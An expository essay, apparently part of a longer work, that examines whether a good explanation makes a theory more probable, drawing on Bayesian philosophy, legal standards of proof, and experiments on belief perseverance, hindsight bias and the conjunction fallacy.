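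Davey therefore adds a second condition, that people must be justified in believing the theory would remain the best if research continued freely. One source of such confidence is what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a severe test, which a theory would very probably fail if it were false. When the physicist Jean Perrin studied Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid, he wanted to rule out causes outside the liquid. He argued that any such cause, known or unknown, would make the particles move in a coordinated pattern, and he found no such pattern. In terms of Bayes' rule, Perrin showed that a class of theories had a low likelihood without having to list them. This makes only the part of the catch-all hypothesis that concerns outside causes manageable.

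Every bad lot fails one of Davey's two conditions, so none of them is a counterexample to the restricted rule. But the restriction excludes much of what people do when they pick the best explanation. An owner who has heard two stories and prefers one has no idea whether it would survive further investigation. Davey also leaves open whether the restricted inference is redundant, since evidence that shows a theory will remain the best explanation may already justify believing it.

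Davey accepts that if an asteroid destroyed the forest, it would become easier to be justified in believing that Bigfoot had never lived there, because no further search could change the ranking. This is hard to reconcile with probability, because the asteroid strike is equally probable whether or not Bigfoot lived there, and so it should not change the probability that Bigfoot did.

### A bonus for explaining

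Van Fraassen's second objection concerns people who follow Bayes' rule but then give the best explanation extra probability. They can be led to accept bets that each look fair to them but together lose money whatever happens.

Suppose the owner knows that takings have fallen but hasn't yet checked which meals are affected. On the earlier figures, a lunch-only loss has a probability of 80 in 300, and if that is what the accounts show, roadworks will have a probability of 75 per cent. But the owner's policy is to add ten percentage points for the best explanation, making 85. A bookmaker who knows this offers three deals:

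1. The owner pays £2.67 for a ticket worth £10 if the loss is lunch-only.
2. The owner sells for £75 a ticket worth £100 if roadworks are to blame. The sale is cancelled if the loss is not lunch-only.
3. If the loss is lunch-only, the owner buys the second ticket back for £85, which now seems a fair price.

If the loss is lunch-only, the owner gains £10 from the first ticket and loses £10 on the second. If it isn't, the first ticket is worthless and the other deals never happen. Either way, the owner loses the £2.67 paid for the first ticket.

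Some defenders of a bonus answer that a person who sees the trap can refuse the bets. The philosopher Igor Douven also points to computer simulations in which a bonus helps people become confident of the truth sooner. But a bonus causes a problem even when no one is betting. Of the 80 restaurants with a lunch-only loss, 60 (75 per cent) have roadworks, so someone who is 85 per cent sure is overconfident. If the priors and likelihoods are right, a bonus makes beliefs less accurate on average. It may still help when speed matters more than accuracy, or when the priors or likelihoods are wrong in a way that the bonus happens to correct.

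Lipton's reply doesn't rely on the bonus. People rarely know priors and likelihoods directly, and thinking about explanations helps them estimate both. An owner who imagines customers passing a drill at noon and a quiet street at eight can estimate how probable a lunch-only loss would be if the roadworks were the cause. This use of explanation is coherent, but it works only to the extent that the explanations people find good are also probable.

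### Explanatory values as parts of Bayes' rule

Wojtowicz and DeDeo propose that the qualities people value in an explanation correspond to different parts of Bayes' rule. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the parts can be written side by side. If the evidence E consists of the separate facts e₁, e₂ and so on, then:

log P(H|E) = Σ log P(eᵢ|H) + log [P(E|H) / Π P(eᵢ|H)] + log P(H) + constant

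The first term, called descriptiveness, measures how well the explanation predicts each fact on its own. The second, co-explanation, measures how much better it predicts the facts together than it would if they were unrelated. The prior, P(H), covers simplicity and anything else people can judge before seeing the evidence. The constant is the same for every explanation.

For example, suppose the restaurant and the café next door both have a busy lunch on the same day. If the roadworks are hurting both, each might have a busy lunch half the time, but usually on the same days, when the road crew is away, so the probability that both are busy might be 0.4. If their troubles are unrelated, each might still be busy half the time, but the probability that both are is 0.25. Either busy lunch alone is equally likely under both theories, so the 1.6 to 1 ratio in favour of the roadworks comes entirely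 from co-explanation.

Bayes' rule gives every term the same weight, and Wojtowicz and DeDeo suggest that many bad explanations come from weighting the terms unequally. People who overweight descriptiveness treat related facts as if they were independent, while those who overweight co-explanation overgeneralise, because they prefer one account that covers everything to one that allows exceptions. Conspiracy theories do well on both terms because they account for odd details that the official story leaves out and link those details through a hidden cause. They lack simplicity, however, since they need ever more assumptions to explain the contrary evidence and the cover-up.

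Giving the prior the wrong weight can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a conspiracy theory makes the evidence 1,000 times as probable as the official account does, but the prior odds against it are 100,000 to 1. The posterior odds are then 100 to 1 against. Someone who halves the prior's weight in the logarithmic sum is in effect using prior odds of about 316 to 1 against, and concludes that the conspiracy is about three times as probable as the official account.

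Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite an experiment in which people who were led to see false correlations in stock returns became more inclined to believe conspiracy theories. This result fits the proposal, but the experiment doesn't measure anyone's weights. The equation is not evidence that people's sense of a good explanation follows it either, because it is true of any explanation with any prior.

Their list of values also includes some that Bayes' rule doesn't generally reward. They say that making definite predictions or connecting many different things can count in a theory's favor before any evidence comes in, though either can also count against it. The theory that a coin was fixed to land in one exact sequence made very definite predictions, but its prior was tiny.

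### Probable theories and informative ones

Even if explaining the evidence well does not in itself make a theory more probable, it may still matter, because people want more from a theory than probability. In *Assessing theories, Bayes style*, Huber (2007) argues that a good theory must be both plausible, meaning probable given the evidence, and informative, meaning that it rules out many possibilities. These aims conflict, because adding a claim to a theory rules out more possibilities but can never make the theory more probable.

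One score that fits Huber's account adds the probability of the theory given the evidence to the prior probability that the theory is false, then subtracts 1. The prior probability of falsehood measures informativeness, because a bold theory is more likely to be false before the evidence is considered. The score equals P(H|E) − P(H), the amount by which the evidence has raised the theory's probability. The table applies the score to the restaurant, assuming that noise is the main problem in half of all roadworks cases, whatever the pattern of losses.

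| Theory | Before the evidence | After the evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either the competitor or the roadworks | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| The roadworks | 33% | 75% | +42 |
| The roadworks, mainly through noise | 17% | 38% | +21 |
| The competitor | 67% | 25% | −42 |

The first theory is certain if there are no other candidates, but it gets no credit because the owner learns nothing new from it. The third is more informative than the second, but the evidence for its extra detail is too weak to make up for its lower probability.

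Huber also asks whether lovely theories are probable, taking "lovely" to mean informative. Before there is any evidence, they are not, because the more a theory claims, the less probable it is. But he proves that if the evidence eventually distinguishes every possible state of the world from every other, suitable scores will almost surely come to rank true theories above false ones, and stronger true theories above the weaker ones they imply. This happens after a finite number of observations, though an inquirer cannot tell when that point has been reached. The result is a reason to keep working with informative theories, but Huber says that "accepting" a theory in his sense does not mean believing it.

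### A reason to investigate

The philosopher Rune Nyrup argues in *How Explanatory Reasoning Justifies Pursuit* (2015) that a good explanation gives people a reason to investigate a theory rather than to believe it. The idea goes back to Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that if a theory would make a surprising fact unsurprising, there is reason to suspect that the theory is true, and that the next step is to test it.

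This can be rational. Suppose a research group has time to test only one of two theories. The first has a probability of 0.4 but would bring only 5 units of understanding, on some agreed scale, if it proved true. The second has a probability of 0.1 but would bring 50. The expected gain is 2 units from the first test and 5 from the second, so if the tests require the same time and money, the group should test the less probable theory. Loveliness adds something to prior and likelihood here, but only in choosing what to do next.

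This view also makes sense of how scientists treat a leading theory they don't yet trust. According to Davey, even David Brewster, who refused to believe the wave theory of light, seemed willing to give it special attention. The philosopher Michael Shaffer argues that scientists are right to accept the best available explanation provisionally while they keep testing it. Davey agrees that this is good practice but replies that accepting a theory in this way falls short of believing it.

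Nyrup's view is limited because people sometimes have to decide what to believe without investigating further. A jury, for example, has to reach a verdict on the evidence it has heard.

### Plausibility in court

In most American civil cases, the plaintiff must prove each part of the claim by a "preponderance of the evidence", which judges usually explain as more probable than not. In *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof*, Allen and Stein argue that judges and jurors compare the two sides' stories and choose the one that makes more sense. They consider how coherent each story is, how much of the evidence it covers and how clearly it sets out causes and effects. Allen and Stein call this *relative plausibility* and regard it as inference to the best explanation. They argue that courts don't calculate probabilities, and shouldn't.

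They give three reasons for preferring this method to probability. The most important, they think, is that it keeps to the facts of the individual case, because the evidence for the winning story would hardly ever have turned out as it did if the story were false. In Bayes' rule, this is a claim about likelihoods. They also say the method matches how people naturally reason and avoids paradoxes that they think probability leads to.

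One paradox arises when a claim has several parts. Suppose a plaintiff must show that there was a contract and that the defendant broke it. If each part has a probability of 0.7 and the two are independent, the probability of both is 0.49, so the plaintiff loses even though each part is more likely true than not. In another example, from Allen and Stein, a driver sues after a collision. A passer-by testifies that the defendant ran a red light, a doctor describes the driver's injuries, and the driver says that the collision caused them. If the court gives this testimony probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, the product is 0.45. Allen and Stein think the driver should win anyway, because two independent witnesses support the driver's story while the defendant has only his own testimony.

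This argument doesn't remove the problem. If the three numbers already reflect the quality of the witnesses, the driver's full story will be false in about 55 of every 100 such cases, however good it sounds. If the witnesses make the story more credible than that, the numbers were too low. Allen and Stein make a similar point against the legal scholar Edward Cheng, who also proposed comparing the parties' stories but used probabilities. They say a court that refuses to multiply the probabilities will still get 51 of 100 contract cases wrong. They believe their own method avoids this because the better explanation eliminates its rivals, but a rival can be eliminated from the discussion and still be true.

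Their other paradox concerns a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom paid. The organisers sue one spectator at random. The probability that this person is a gatecrasher is 0.501, but it would be absurd to let the organisers win. Allen and Stein answer that the spectator's testimony about having paid is a better story than a bare statistic. But the puzzle as they first state it includes no testimony. Once testimony is added, Bayes' rule can also favour the spectator. The odds that the spectator is a gatecrasher are 501 to 499, so the testimony only has to be about half a per cent more probable from someone who paid than from someone who didn't.

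*A Likelihood Story* (Sullivan, 2019) offers a formal theory that leaves out prior probabilities. For each side, the court takes the version of the facts with the highest likelihood, then divides the plaintiff's or prosecutor's likelihood by the defendant's. In an ordinary civil case, the plaintiff wins if the ratio is above 1. For a criminal conviction, Sullivan suggests a ratio of at least 10.

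Sullivan leaves out priors for the sake of fairness. He imagines a judge who is 80 per cent certain of the plaintiff's claim before the trial because of past dealings with people from the defendant's country. If the evidence then favours the defendant by 3:1, the judge's odds for the plaintiff fall from 4:1 to 4:3, so the plaintiff still wins. Under Sullivan's rule the defendant wins, because only the evidence from the trial counts.

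Without priors, however, a story made to fit the evidence ranks too high. A defence lawyer could suggest that conspirators planted every exhibit, and if they had, the evidence would be nearly certain to appear as it does. Sullivan limits the comparison to facts that "could plausibly be true", but deciding which facts are plausible brings prior probability back as a yes-or-no judgement.

Sullivan offers a guarantee about errors that has the same weakness. If someone fixes two stories in advance and one of them is true, there is at most a one-in-ten chance that the evidence will favour the false one by 10 to 1 or more. The guarantee fails if people choose the best-fitting story after hearing the evidence. For example, after any ten tosses of a fair coin, the theory that the coin was fixed to produce exactly that sequence makes the result about a thousand times more probable than the truth does.

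Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, argues that the two views are compatible. Relative plausibility describes the court's task, which is to compare explanations, and probability theory provides a method for doing it. The argument relies on a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox. Numbers that express plausibility must follow the rules of probability if they respect logic, don't depend on the order in which the evidence is considered, use all the admissible evidence without counting any of it twice, and are the same whenever the state of knowledge is the same. The relative plausibility of two stories is then their posterior odds. Lazic adds that the stories should exclude each other and that the defence should offer a real alternative, not just a denial.

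Lazic presents this as a standard for good reasoning, not a description of jurors, who would often fall short of it. As the Oklahoma earthquakes showed, people's ordinary sense of plausibility doesn't have to obey the rules of probability, and mock-juror experiments have found that the order of the evidence can change verdicts. A juror's feeling that one story is more plausible is therefore not yet a judgement of posterior odds. The requirement of a real alternative is easier to meet, since Allen and Stein report that defendants almost always offer one, although the law doesn't oblige them to.

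One of Lazic's own suggestions also breaks Cox's conditions, which require the full likelihood ratio. When important evidence is missing, as in a murder case without a body, he proposes weakening the ratio by raising it to a power below 1, so that 100 might become 10. It would be more consistent to treat the missing body as evidence, and to compare how probable it is that the police would find no body if the accused were guilty with how probable that is if the alleged victim were still alive.

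Even with the conditions in place, the court has to compare the right alternatives. Lazic says that the contract paradox disappears when the court uses odds, because (0.7/0.3) × (0.7/0.3) gives about 5.4 to 1 for the plaintiff. But that figure compares the probability that both claims are true, 0.49, with the probability that both are false, 0.09. It leaves out the 0.42 probability that exactly one is true, in which case the defendant isn't liable either. The odds that the defendant is liable are therefore 0.49 to 0.51. Lazic also points out that the law may require only that each claim pass the test separately, and that this is a policy choice. Under that rule, a court will sometimes hold a defendant liable when the plaintiff's case as a whole is probably false.

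## Experiments on how explaining a claim raises belief in it

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether explaining a claim makes people believe it more. It usually does, even when an experimenter picked the claim at random.

### The firefighter experiments

Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, studied whether a belief survives when people learn that the evidence for it was made up. In their first experiment, 60 Stanford students read about two firefighters, one successful and one a failure, and saw how each had answered five questions from a test of risk-taking. Half the students read that the successful firefighter had made the risky choices, and the other half read that he had made the cautious ones. Each student then wrote a page explaining the link between risk-taking and success as a firefighter.

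Two cases are very little evidence, but the students easily explained either pattern. They often explained why risk-taking helps by describing a brave firefighter who saves people from a burning building while a timid colleague stands by. They explained why it hurts by describing a firefighter who weighs the dangers before acting while a reckless colleague rushes in and puts lives at risk.

The experimenters then told 40 of the 60 students that the link was fictitious. They said they had chosen at random which link each student would see and did not know the true one. Finally, all the students anonymously gave their own estimates of the percentage of risky choices that successful and unsuccessful firefighters would make on the test. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives a score that is positive if the student thinks risk-taking goes with success.

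Students who had explained why risk-taking helps scored 36.0 on average after learning the truth, and those who had explained why it hurts scored −1.3. Another ten students, who had seen no link and explained nothing, averaged 25.5, so students tended to favour risk-taking from the start. A score of −1.3 means almost no link in either direction, but those students would otherwise have scored much higher.

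Among the 20 students who never learned that the link was fictitious, the averages were 51.8 and −14.2. The correction therefore reduced the gap between the two groups from 66.0 points to 37.3. It is safer to say that more than half of the gap remained than to describe the beliefs as almost intact, as Anderson and colleagues do. They do so because the drop was not statistically significant on a composite of this score and two other measures, but groups of 10 and 20 people are too small to detect a moderate drop reliably, and the second experiment did find one.

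The second experiment tested whether writing an explanation made a difference. It had 60 students in six groups of ten. The experimenters corrected some of the students, this time by telling them that everything about the two firefighters was invented. The table shows the gap between students who saw risk-taking succeed and students who saw caution succeed.

| Measure | Not corrected, no written explanation | Corrected after writing an explanation | Corrected, no written explanation |
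|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated risky choices on the test | 111.4 | 74.3 | 53.5 |
| Predicted success of four new trainees (largest possible gap 8) | 5.2 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Estimated risky choices on five new questions | 80.6 | 67.6 | 36.0 |

Students who had written an explanation held on to their beliefs significantly more on the composite of all three measures, but not on the estimates about the original test alone. On those estimates, students who had seen risk-taking succeed scored 39.0 with a written explanation and 39.5 without one, so the whole difference came from students who had seen caution succeed.

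Beliefs also outlasted the correction in students who had written nothing. These students may have explained the link to themselves, but the experiment couldn't show whether they did. It also had no group that wrote an explanation and never received the correction, so writing might have strengthened the belief at the start or protected it afterwards.

In the first experiment, some students offered a general reason why risk-taking should help or hurt, while others only restated what the two firefighters had chosen. Beliefs persisted more among those who gave a general reason, which would still apply if the two cases were fictitious. The second experiment found a correlation in the same direction, but it was weaker and not significant.

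The students do not seem to have doubted the correction. In interviews afterwards, all of them could describe it accurately and none suspected a trick. They thought the link they had explained was the real one. One student who had explained why risk-taking helps warned the experimenters that nobody would ever believe the opposite, although students in the other group had been persuaded of it.

Anderson and colleagues emphasise that they could lead people to opposite beliefs "with equal ease". If people can explain a claim equally well whether it is true or false, their ability to explain it has a likelihood ratio of 1, so by Bayes' rule it should not change how strongly they believe the claim.

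### Assuming that a claim is true

Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed experiments of this kind and proposed that people explain a claim by temporarily assuming it is true and considering how well it could account for the evidence. This is a sensible way to explain a claim, but it changes how people frame the problem, how they read the evidence and what further information they look for.

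A student who has to explain why risk-taking helps firefighters, for example, stops asking whether it helps or hurts and looks only for ways it helps. Fires spread quickly, which could be a reason for haste or for care, but the student treats it as a reason for haste. When searching for examples, the student thinks of daring rescues and not of firefighters who died through recklessness. Afterward, the student still has these reasons and examples in mind, and has collected none for the other side.

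The student has in effect estimated the likelihood of one theory but not of its rival. If this is the problem, asking people to explain the opposite claim too should help, as Anderson and colleagues suggested.

According to Koehler, any task that makes people treat a claim as true should raise their confidence in it, whether or not they write an explanation. Studies of imagined events support this. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) summarises research in which people who imagined or explained how a hypothetical outcome might come about consistently rated it as more probable than people who had not. These studies gave people no false evidence, so the effect does not depend on a failure to correct for it. But each of the three changes Koehler describes would raise confidence, so the rise alone can't show which was responsible.

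### Outcomes people already know

People who know how an event turned out already take the outcome to be true, so they don't have to assume it. If Koehler is right, they should think the outcome was more probable than they would have thought beforehand. This is *hindsight bias*, and the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff began the experimental work on it with *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003).

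Fischhoff gave students in Israel a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and knew how to fight in the mountains, where the British commanders had little experience. Some students read only this account. The others, in four groups, also read a final sentence stating the outcome, which was different for each group and false for three of them. All the students then estimated how probable each of the four outcomes had been, given the facts in the account.

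| Outcome | Students who read no outcome | Students who read that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment using four different events. In all 24 comparisons, an outcome seemed more probable to students who thought it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

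The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. According to one sentence in the account, British officers had learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students rated the relevance of this sentence at 5.8 on a scale from 1 to 7 if they thought the British had won, and at 4.1 if they thought the Gurkhas had. Koehler describes this kind of change in how people read evidence.

Some of the shift in probability could be reasonable, because an outcome is evidence about how probable it was. Fischhoff imagines someone who has seen the Gurkhas win two of four such wars and then learns that they have won another. Going by that record, the person could raise the probability of a Gurkha victory from 50 to 60 per cent, about the same as the average shift in the experiment.

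A second experiment gives stronger evidence of a mistake. Fischhoff told students the outcome but asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. On average, their estimates for the reported outcome were 9.2 points higher than those of students who really hadn't known. Fischhoff also describes a study of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. People wrote down their predictions before the trips, and later remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened.

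This matters for ranking theories because someone who estimates a likelihood after seeing the evidence may set it too high. Suppose the restaurant owner favours the theory that a competitor is to blame, and raises the likelihood of a lunch-only loss under that theory by ten percentage points, from 0.1 to 0.2. If the owner doesn't also raise it under the roadworks theory, the likelihood ratio in favour of roadworks falls from 6 to 3.

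Fischhoff did not ask the students to explain the outcome, so these experiments support Koehler's mechanism only indirectly. Fischhoff's preferred account is similar: people try to make a coherent whole of everything they know about an event, including how it ended. In a third experiment, students who knew an outcome also gave more reasons for their estimates than students who didn't know it. But there are other possible causes. For example, people might start from 100 per cent, since the event did happen, and then not adjust far enough downwards.

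FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's work and two failures. In 2021, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome, using 890 participants, and found a medium-sized effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The failed attempts, by Pinto in 2024 and Seda and colleagues in 2025, also examined symptoms of depression, and Seda and colleagues concluded that the original experiment replicates poorly. The size of Chen and colleagues' study makes it hard to dismiss hindsight bias altogether, but the failures are a reason not to rely on the size of the shifts Fischhoff found.

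In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff treats the bias as a form of overconfidence. People who don't notice how much an event has taught them underestimate how much they still have to learn, and the future may surprise them more than the past seems to have.

### Inventing hypotheses and judging them

Explaining also helps people learn. Brockbank and Walker (2022), in *Explanation impacts hypothesis generation, but not evaluation, during learning*, tested whether explaining helps people think of better hypotheses or changes how they judge the ones they already have.

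In the first experiment, 86 students saw eight fishing lures, each made of two coloured shapes, and learned which ones had caught fish. After each lure, half the students explained why it might or might not have worked, and the other half described it. The rule was that lures with a pointed shape at the bottom caught fish. When the students later had to state the best rule, 51.2 per cent of those who had explained the lures gave a correct one, compared with 18.6 per cent of those who had described them.

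The explainers did not remember the lures any better, and they mentioned fewer features. But they were much more likely to use general terms, such as "pointy" instead of "triangle", and to suggest how a lure might work. Some of their suggestions went far beyond the evidence, for example that a lure smelled like something fish enjoy.

The students then rated six possible rules while looking at the results for all eight lures. The two groups gave similar ratings. In a simple comparison, explainers rated the correct rule slightly higher, but the difference disappeared in an analysis that allowed for differences between individuals. Brockbank and Walker therefore ran a second experiment with 164 students, who rated eight rules without having to state one of their own first. On a scale from 1 to 100, explainers gave the correct rule an average of 81.1 and describers 84.9. None of the differences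 between the groups was significant.

This seems to contradict Koehler's view that explaining changes how people evaluate evidence, but the tasks were different. Koehler's review covers people who explained or imagined one particular possibility. Brockbank and Walker's students explained results and could come up with any rule. They then saw several rival rules and all the evidence, so the rating task prompted them to make the comparison that Koehler says people fail to make on their own.

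The two findings may be compatible. If explaining affects which hypotheses come to mind, it can raise confidence in one of them without distorting how people judge any of them. Suppose the restaurant owner correctly estimates every prior and likelihood but, after explaining how a competitor could be to blame, doesn't think of the roadworks. The competitor is then the only candidate, and the owner is certain of a theory that should have a probability of 25 per cent. Neither set of experiments tested this directly. A new experiment could have people explain a single rule chosen by the experimenter, then show rival rules to only half of them before asking everyone how probable the explained rule is.

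The ratings also do not rule out some effect on judgement. For the correct rule, the reported averages and spreads imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 11 points lower for explainers to about 4 points higher, so a large boost is improbable. But a just-so story is more like a rule that has an appealing mechanism and fits only some of the evidence. One such rule, that lures shaped like a fish's body catch fish, was consistent with six of the eight results, and explainers rated it 5.1 points higher than describers did. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the interval, from about 4 points lower to 14 points higher, also includes larger increases.

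Brockbank and Walker mention an earlier study, involving subtle statistical reasoning, in which explaining did seem to affect how people evaluated hypotheses. They suggest that explaining may matter more when hypotheses are harder to judge. Most real theories are harder to judge than a rule about eight visible lures.

### When explaining should raise belief

Believing a claim more after explaining it is not always a mistake. Anderson and colleagues concede that even worthless data might lead people to notice a real cause they had overlooked, or to remember genuine evidence they had given too little weight. A student who thinks of real fires in which boldness saved lives still has that evidence after learning the two firefighters were fictitious.

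The task determines which evidence people look for. Suppose a student knows of three real fires in which boldness helped and three in which it did harm, and each fire favours one side by 2 to 1. Together they leave the odds unchanged. A student who has to explain why boldness helps may recall only the three fires that support it and multiply the odds by 8. A student with the same knowledge who has to explain why boldness does harm may recall only the other three and divide the odds by 8. Both use genuine evidence, but neither accounts for having searched on one side only.

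People who allowed for a one-sided search would ask whether they had found more support than they expected. If risk-taking worked better in most real fires, students looking for examples of its success would find more than they expected, and students looking for examples of successful caution would find fewer. Both groups should then come to think better of risk-taking. But in the second firefighter experiment, explaining moved the corrected groups further apart. On the five new questions, it raised the average from 26.1 to 37.1 for students who had seen risk-taking succeed, and lowered it from −9.9 to −30.5 for those who had seen caution succeed. With ten students in each group, these averages are imprecise, but the pattern suggests that people did not allow for a one-sided search.

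People have better reason to believe a claim more when somebody else explains it. *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim* (Tešić and Hahn, 2023) reports five experiments in which people read claims with or without an explanation. One claim was that quarantines ended the Black Death. The explanation added that people avoided the infected, stayed at home where they could and, if they were rich, fled to the country. In the first experiment, with 130 participants and five such claims, average confidence in the claims was 59 per cent without an explanation and 70 per cent with one.

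Later experiments presented the claims in conversations, and participants also judged how reliable the speaker was. They judged speakers more reliable when the speakers gave an explanation, and in the second experiment this difference in perceived reliability statistically accounted for about 90 per cent of the explanation's effect on confidence in the claim. In the fifth experiment, with 959 participants, Tešić and Hahn varied whether the speaker was an expert. An explanation raised confidence from 49 to 60 per cent when the speaker was not an expert, but only from 65 to 70 per cent when the speaker was an expert.

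A listener who follows Bayes' rule could show the same pattern. Suppose that people who know a subject are right 90 per cent of the time and can give a good explanation 80 per cent of the time, while people who are guessing are right 50 per cent of the time and can give one 40 per cent of the time. A good explanation therefore doubles the odds that the speaker knows the subject. If a stranger is as likely to know the subject as to be guessing, hearing a good explanation raises the probability of the claim from 70 to 77 per cent. If the speaker is an expert who is 95 per cent likely to know the subject, the explanation raises the probability only from 88 to 89 per cent.

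The experiments do not show whether people raised their confidence by the right amount, because they did not establish how often such speakers give good explanations for false claims. Tešić and Hahn also used only explanations that people in an earlier study had rated as good, and they note that a poor one might lower confidence. Prior knowledge also mattered. For example, many participants said they trusted the claim about vaccines because they already knew how vaccines work. Tešić and Hahn cite earlier findings that explanations have little effect on people who already hold a strong opinion.

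This defence does not apply to the firefighter experiments, in which the students wrote their own explanations for a link that the experimenters had chosen at random. It is also weaker for claims that anyone can explain. In the fifth experiment, a non-expert with an explanation was almost as convincing as an expert without one (60 per cent compared with 65). That is reasonable if the explanation takes knowledge to produce, but if someone guessing could have produced it as easily, it is not evidence that the speaker knows the subject, and only the facts it contains can support the claim.

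## Experiments on detail, simplicity and order in judging explanations

The firefighter experiments compared people who had explained a claim with people who hadn't. In other experiments, psychologists vary the explanation itself by adding a detail, changing the number of causes or rearranging the same facts, and then ask people how good or how probable it is. In many of these tasks, probability theory determines the right answer.

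### The conjunction fallacy

Two things can't both be true more often than one of them is true:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Two claims can't be more likely to both be true than either one is alone, whether or not they are related. For example, every restaurant with roadworks outside and a new competitor round the corner also has roadworks outside. Judging the combination more probable than one of its parts is called the *conjunction fallacy*.

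Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested the rule with a description of Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. People ranked eight statements about her by probability. One was that she is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Among students with no training in statistics, 89 per cent ranked the feminist bank teller higher, as did 85 per cent of doctoral students who had taken advanced courses in probability and decision theory.

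Tversky and Kahneman had expected people to notice the mistake when both statements were on the same list. They then made the comparison more and more obvious.

| Task | Participants | Favoured the feminist bank teller |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable of the two statements | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate the probability of each statement | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Rate each, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
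| Choose one statement to bet on for $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate the probability of each statement | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

Doctors made the same mistake in their own field. In one of five problems given to 103 specialists in internal medicine, a woman of 55 had a blood clot in the lung after a gallbladder operation. The doctors ranked six possibilities by how probable it was that she would experience them. Across the five problems, an average of 91 per cent ranked a typical symptom together with an untypical one, such as shortness of breath and partial paralysis, above the untypical symptom alone. The instructions said that the patient could have more than one of the conditions, and 60 of the 62 doctors who were asked said they had not assumed that a listed symptom was the patient's only one.

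### How an added cause makes a scenario more convincing

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together.

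The invasion makes the scenario more convincing because it supplies a reason for the break. Suppose an invasion had a probability of 1 per cent and would lead to a break 30 per cent of the time, so that the two together had a probability of 0.3 per cent. If breaks for all other reasons had a probability of 0.2 per cent, a break of any kind had a probability of 0.5 per cent. But a reader of the detailed scenario can easily imagine the break following the invasion, and Tversky and Kahneman suggest that this conditional probability, here 30 per cent, raises the estimate for the whole scenario. If the break is the evidence, the 30 per cent is the likelihood of the invasion theory, and the 1 per cent that the reader neglects is its prior.

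No forecaster saw both versions, so none of them contradicted themselves. The group that read only about the break may not have thought of Poland and may have guessed too low. The two sets of estimates can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which was less accurate.

Another problem shows that people's judgements depend on the connection between the two parts as well as on their separate probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman told students that a health survey had picked a Mr F. at random. Of 115 students, 58 per cent thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the detail about age concerned a different man, Mr G., 29 per cent of 90 students thought the combination more probable. Mr G. was as likely as Mr F. to be over 55, but his age could not help to explain Mr F.'s heart attack.

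A motive can have the same effect. Students read about a Mr P., a mild-mannered businessman with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked the possible findings of a police investigation by likelihood. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23 per cent ranked it above his being a drug addict, but 50 per cent did when the option added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. He might have killed the man for some other reason, so the motive could only make the claim less probable. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive raises the judged probability when it is reasonable, fairly probable in itself and not something people would have thought of at once. They warn that a lawyer can make a case more convincing by guessing at an unknown motive.

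### What people may be reporting instead of probability

Some psychologists doubt that these answers are errors about probability. Someone who sees "bank teller" next to "feminist bank teller" may take the first to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, in which case the popular answer breaks no rule of probability. The "whether or not" wording excludes this reading and reduced the figure to 57 per cent, so misreading may account for part of the effect, though it is hard to see how it could account for the rest.

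It also doesn't explain students' answers to a dice problem that used neither the word "and" nor the word "probability". The die had four green faces and two red ones, and the students could win $25 if a sequence they chose turned up in 20 rolls. One sequence was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, so it could never appear without the shorter one. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65 per cent chose the longer sequence, in which the share of green is closer to the die's.

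People may instead be reporting how strongly the description supports each option. Suppose that out of 1,000 bank tellers, 100 are active feminists. Ten of those feminists fit Linda's description, and so do 9 of the other 900 tellers. The description then fits 10 per cent of feminist bank tellers and 1.9 per cent of all bank tellers, so the likelihood ratio is about 5 to 1 in favour of "feminist bank teller". But only 10 of the 19 tellers who fit the description are feminists. Linda is therefore about half as likely to be a feminist bank teller as to be a bank teller, because the prior probability was only a tenth as high.

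If this reading is right, people here follow something close to a likelihood and neglect the prior. They correctly see which option the description favours, but they give that option as their answer when the question is about posterior probability. Someone who hears a noise in the attic and concludes that gremlins are bowling there makes the same mistake, since bowling gremlins would explain the noise but are very improbable to begin with.

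Several of Tversky and Kahneman's results fit this account. A separate group of 88 students ranked the statements by how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each class, and their average ranks correlated at 0.98 with the ranks for probability. When the experimenters left out the description and called Linda only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the conjunction rule. People can also distinguish support from frequency when the question requires it. In one group, 65 per cent said that being divorced more than four times was more representative of a Hollywood actress than voting Democratic, but 83 per cent of another group said that more actresses vote Democratic than have been divorced that often.

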